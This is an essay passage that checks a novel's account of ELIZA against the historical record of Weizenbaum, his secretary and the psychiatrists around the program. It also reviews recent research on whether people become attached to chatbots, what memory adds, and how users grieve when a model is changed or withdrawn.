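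Weizenbaum had doubts like Karl's before he wrote ELIZA. In a 1962 magazine article on a program for playing the board game gomoku, he wrote that the author of an "artificially intelligent" program was "clearly setting out to fool some observers for some time". His mock measure of success, which Shrager quotes in full, was the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by how long it took them to notice. So Karl's distrust of a convincing machine is true to the Weizenbaum of the 1960s, even if his refusal to give MARY a memory isn't.

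This makes one of Hall's remarks hard to defend. She told The Rumpus that Ada Lovelace, the first women programmers, Turing and Weizenbaum had all heard that their intelligence or humanity was inferior, and that she was moved by how they "championed artificial intelligence". Being told he was inferior fits Weizenbaum, a Jewish refugee from Nazi Germany. Championing AI fits Turing, but in the 1970s Weizenbaum was attacking his colleagues for overselling it, as IEEE's *Joseph Weizenbaum* (1995) recounts. In an obituary for *The Independent*, Martin Campbell-Kelly calls him "AI's sternest critic" from 1976 onwards.

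The best support for "championed" is Weizenbaum's 1967 paper, in which he improves his program and argues for a limited kind of machine understanding. Even there, he was mostly asking people to be precise about what "understanding" meant. Hall clearly knew about his objections, since she had described them on the radio a few months earlier, and she was probably generalising about a group of people she admired. The remark fits Ruth much better than it fits Weizenbaum, the model for Karl.

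Hall doesn't name a real-life model for Ruth in either interview, and the reviewers don't propose one. Weizenbaum's wife was also called Ruth (née Manes), and their marriage ended too. Hall may have taken the name from her, but that isn't evidence that the real Ruth had anything to do with ELIZA or wanted it to remember anyone.

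## Do people become attached to programs that do not understand them?

The best-known evidence that anyone became attached to ELIZA is a story Weizenbaum told several times about his secretary, with slightly different details each time. In 1967 he wrote that she had watched him work on the program for a long time and one day asked to try it. She knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him if he would mind leaving the room. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), she starts typing without first asking to try it, and he infers that she "surely knew it to be merely a computer program" because she had watched him work for months. In a recording played on the podcast 99% Invisible, he says that he asked her to his office, sat her down at the keyboard and looked over her shoulder to check that everything was working.

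Weizenbaum's secretary asks him to leave the room in every version of the story, so she probably did. But the versions suggest different reasons. If she had asked for a turn, she was already curious about the program. If he sat her down and read over her shoulder, she had an ordinary reason to want her boss out of the room.

Later writers often confuse the secretary with the "young lady" of the published conversation, who complains about her boyfriend. Berry and Ciston (2024), members of the team that studies ELIZA's code, compared several versions of that conversation and found that the woman's lines had changed. In a text dated 22 March 1965, she hopes to get along with her father, whereas the printed version has her mother. "He's right. I am unhappy" became "It's true. I am unhappy". The wording became fixed only in 1966, and Berry and Ciston think Weizenbaum probably drew on more than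 one conversation. They wonder whether the women were composites or a running joke at MIT, though they accept that a real secretary used the program.

The editing barely weakens the conversation as evidence about ELIZA, because the recovered code gives nearly the same replies to the printed lines. But the conversation is poor evidence about a distressed young woman, because somebody tidied her lines and more than one person may have typed them.

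Nobody has published either woman's name. McCarty (2023), in *Weizenbaum's secretary*, asked a scholars' mailing list who the secretary was, having never seen a citation that named her. Berry and Ciston searched the lists of support staff at Project MAC, the MIT programme that housed ELIZA, but couldn't identify her. Someone who worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s told them that his secretary was also the original "young lady". If so, the two women were the same person. In August 2024, Berry and Ciston added that they believed they knew the secretary's name and were debating how to acknowledge her. They also recommend an article by Rebecca Roach, who searched for the secretary herself.

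Hall's version is much more dramatic than the record. In an NPR interview that Michigan Public republished, she mentioned stories about women at the lab who fell in love with ELIZA and sat up all night confiding in it. The record describes only one woman, Weizenbaum's secretary, who exchanged a few sentences with ELIZA and then asked for privacy. It mentions no love affair or all-night sessions, and Weizenbaum doesn't say what she typed next. There is better evidence that people told ELIZA secrets. *Faking It*, Jacqueline Feldman's article in Real Life, recounts that when Weizenbaum proposed to record people's sessions, they accused him of spying on their "most intimate thoughts". Hall did call these accounts stories, and they may have been useful to her as a novelist, since they describe Ruth Dettman much better than they describe the secretary.

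### The psychiatrists

Psychiatrists probably believed in ELIZA more than the women in the lab did. Weizenbaum told the historian Pamela McCorduck, in an interview that Berry and Ciston quote, that many psychiatrists around Cambridge were "instant converts" who urged him to develop the program for treatment. His collaborators at Massachusetts General Hospital were more cautious. Weizenbaum's friend Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist, had worked at an underfunded state hospital where patients saw a therapist perhaps once a month. Colby thought that a program with some therapeutic knowledge could help such people, and that they might speak more freely to a machine. In 1975 the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined networks of computer therapists in something like telephone booths.

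Weizenbaum was appalled because, as Hall explains his objection, it is dishonest for a machine to say it understands you or feels your pain when it can do neither. ELIZA did print that it was sorry to hear the young lady was depressed. Colby went further and told an interviewer that if you typed that you were depressed, he would sympathise "and so will the machine". Weizenbaum called this "a con job". McCorduck remembers him telling professional meetings that Colby's work was wicked and Colby deserved punishment for it.

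A designer can meet the charge of dishonesty by deleting the sympathetic sentences and telling users that they are typing to a program. Woebot, a more recent therapy program described by 99% Invisible, openly presents itself as a robot. But Weizenbaum also believed that some work requires human understanding, which disclosure does not provide. *Artificial Humanities* (Beguš, 2025) reports his view that chatbots had no place in medicine because a machine could never understand anybody on a human level. This objection is harder to answer than the charge of dishonesty, but also harder to prove. Colby replied that the need for a warm human body in the room was an opinion and not a fact. A patient who sees a therapist once a month might reasonably want to find out whether a program can help.

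### Does a wish for privacy show belief?

Weizenbaum concluded in 1976 that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The story of the secretary doesn't support this. A delusion is a false belief, and by his own account she had no false belief about what she was using. Her request for privacy shows that the typing felt personal, but people want privacy when they write a diary too, and they don't think the notebook understands them. The users who objected to the recordings were reasonably worried that Weizenbaum would read them.

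According to Feldman's summary, the scholar Elizabeth Wilson takes the secretary's enthusiasm as a kind of imaginative play that ELIZA's users enjoyed. Weizenbaum's accounts don't rule this out. His 1966 paper contains better evidence that users were deceived. He remarked there that some subjects, who evidently did hold a false belief, were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but the remark leaves out how many there were and what they had heard beforehand.

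This is usually called the ELIZA effect, which has two best-known definitions. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, called it "the susceptibility of people to read far more understanding than is warranted" into words that a computer strings together. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, described a tendency to "treat responsive computer programs as more intelligent than they really are". Hofstadter's definition concerns what people believe about a program, while Turkle's can also cover people who know its limits but still treat it as more intelligent than it is. The secretary may fit Turkle's definition, but there is no good evidence that she fits Hofstadter's.

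Both definitions depend on knowing how much the program understands. This is easy with ELIZA, because anyone can read its rules, but harder with large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote in 2026 that he totally forgets that Anthropic's model Claude is a machine, and that he hides his doubts about its consciousness for fear of hurting its feelings. Gleick, in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, calls this the ELIZA effect. Dawkins, who has decided that Claude is conscious, would say that he sees nothing in Claude that isn't there. Researchers can measure how attached people become without settling who is right.

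### Experiments with ELIZA's successors

ELIZA fools few people who are looking for a machine. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen recruited 284 students and online workers. Each judge typed to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was human. Judges picked ELIZA in 31 of 133 games, or 23%, where random guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with minimal instructions, did no better at 21%. Judges picked GPT-4.5, instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang, over the actual human in 73% of its games. Much stronger models have since replaced both GPT models.

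People are bad at this task, which makes ELIZA's quarter of the games less impressive, even for a program from the 1960s. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports an earlier test in which judges held one conversation at a time. They took ELIZA for human 22% of the time and real humans for human only 67% of the time. In the 2025 test, one judge chose ELIZA over a human witness because the witness seemed too hostile to be human.

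A person can also be fooled by a program without becoming attached to it. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) counts a bond with a machine as an attachment only if the person seeks contact with it, feels distress at separation, and says that the relationship matters, and if all this continues after the novelty has worn off. Nothing we know about the secretary meets this standard. Ruth comes much closer, since by Karl's account she talks only to MARY.

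In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether a program's manner can create such feelings. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each, for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation for comparison.

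The warmer versions did make people more attached. Their users reported about 6 points more sadness at the end of conversations than users of the colder ones, and felt about 10 points more understood by the program. Moderate warmth had the strongest effect, and too much put people off. At first people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (on a scale of 100), but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The feeling of being understood declined too, while sadness at parting rose, mostly in the last week of the month, when people were about to lose their daily access. People came to want the program more even though they enjoyed it less, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

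This study tests Karl's fear better than anything in the ELIZA record, because participants were randomly assigned to the warm program. The effects are modest, and feeling a bit sad at the end of a study is much less serious than leaving your husband for a computer. But the participants were ordinary adults who weren't looking for a companion, and each conversation lasted only minutes.

The subject of conversation also mattered. Kirk and colleagues assigned some people to discuss emotional topics with the program and others to debate British politics with it. The first group relied on the program about 9 points more than the second. Warmth added only about 3 points.

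Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, got a different result when they had 981 people use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. After adjusting for time spent, people assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones but a little less dependent on the program. The two trials used different comparisons and measures, so they don't flatly contradict each other, but neither shows that confiding in a program reliably makes people depend on it.

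Fang and colleagues are usually quoted for finding that heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with real people, even after allowing for how they had started. This is only a correlation. The experimenters assigned the type of chatbot, but participants chose how long to talk, and somebody having a bad month may well talk longer. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole group. That doesn't show much either, because there was no group without a chatbot, and the researchers mention holidays and the season as possible causes.

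Voice users were somewhat less lonely and less dependent than text users, though the advantage faded with heavy use. Most participants were not heavy users. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the study required. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, notes that they earned $100 for finishing, so many of them probably treated the daily conversation as a small job.

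People can start to become attached to a program even if it has no body and wasn't designed for companionship. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people who talked to a plain study chatbot and found signs of attachment from the first week, linked to how much agency they saw in it. Their earlier experience with AI companions strongly influenced how they saw the new one, so the attachment can't be attributed entirely to the plain chatbot. Still, the finding weakens the idea that only the babybots' bodies made them dangerous.

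### Does memory make people more attached?

Kirk and colleagues also tested something close to what Ruth wanted by randomly varying whether the model could use a person's earlier conversations. Memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. Karl would have expected a difference, but because liking and attachment diverged in this trial, he could argue that memory might make people more attached to a program without making them like it more. A month of short chats is also little material compared with the murdered sister's diary that Ruth wanted to put in.

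People who already have a bond with a program describe memory as far more important. In interviews for *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), nearly every emotionally bonded participant expressed strong distress at the thought of losing the shared memories or the program itself. Because the participants had already bonded, their distress can't show that memory caused the bond. But it does suggest that they value shared memories, which MARY3 says Gaby gave her doll.

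Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, found similar feelings among younger users. They analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classed as probably by or about teenagers. Users described comfort, a place to explore who they were, and practice for difficult conversations with people, but also dependence, neglected schoolwork and withdrawal from friends. Some who knew the program was artificial still felt guilt, obligation or grief, which is roughly Gaby's situation. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so their sample can't show how common these experiences are, and they couldn't verify anyone's age.

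Memory can also make conversations with a companion worse. Participants in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) described welcome moments when a companion returned to an earlier topic, and unwelcome ones when it brought up something they would rather have left alone. The paper treats whether, when and how to use a memory as separate design decisions, while Karl and Ruth argue only about whether MARY should have a memory at all.

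Some people have already tried a version of Ruth's plan. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) studies posts about Character.AI, a service on which users create their own characters. It describes people who made chatbots of the dead, including one who made a chatbot of a late girlfriend, and treats this as a way of dealing with grief. The study also found emotional attachment in about a fifth of all the posts, though people who post about a chatbot are more likely than most to have strong feelings about it.

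### What happens when the program changes or disappears?

Companies have repeated the novel's confiscation many times on a smaller scale, usually through software updates. When the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, users posted that they were sad and that their companion's personality was completely gone. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews a study that compared these posts with reactions to OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both changes angered people, but the Replika posts contained more sadness and more language that suggested poor mental health.

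The same researchers asked Replika users to imagine losing various things. The users expected to mourn their AI companion more than a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car, and to mourn only a pet more. They expected to be about as disappointed at losing the companion as at losing the other things. This suggests that they would feel more than a customer's annoyance. However, they were only predicting their feelings, and Replika users may not be typical of people in general.

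Users have also become attached to general-purpose programs. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, users protested so strongly that it temporarily restored the old model for paying customers. They called its successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of the GPT models, rejects in its title the idea that the newer models were less empathetic. If it is right, users missed a familiar manner, and an equally kind replacement could fail to console them. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community, describes people trying to carry a companion's personality over to a new model, and others noticing that the personality had drifted even though the model version had not changed.

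*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the GPT-4o protests, argues from earlier research that users often experience such changes as a bereavement. Nearly all this evidence comes from people who chose to post or to have a companion, and companies don't withdraw programs at random. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* concedes that the evidence from shutdowns is uncontrolled, but argues that distress on this scale is hard to attribute to novelty. That seems right, and it supports Hall's guess that taking the dolls away would hurt the children, although none of these studies involves anyone like the girls in the novel who can no longer move.

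How the relationship ends also seems to matter. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that intense grief went together with seeing the program as very human, and that users who thought a change was reversible got stuck trying to fix it. Users who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. Chinn's daughter Ramona, who gave up her doll herself, fared better than Gaby, whose doll the state took. But people who can give up a companion may have been less attached to begin with, and this may be true of Ramona.
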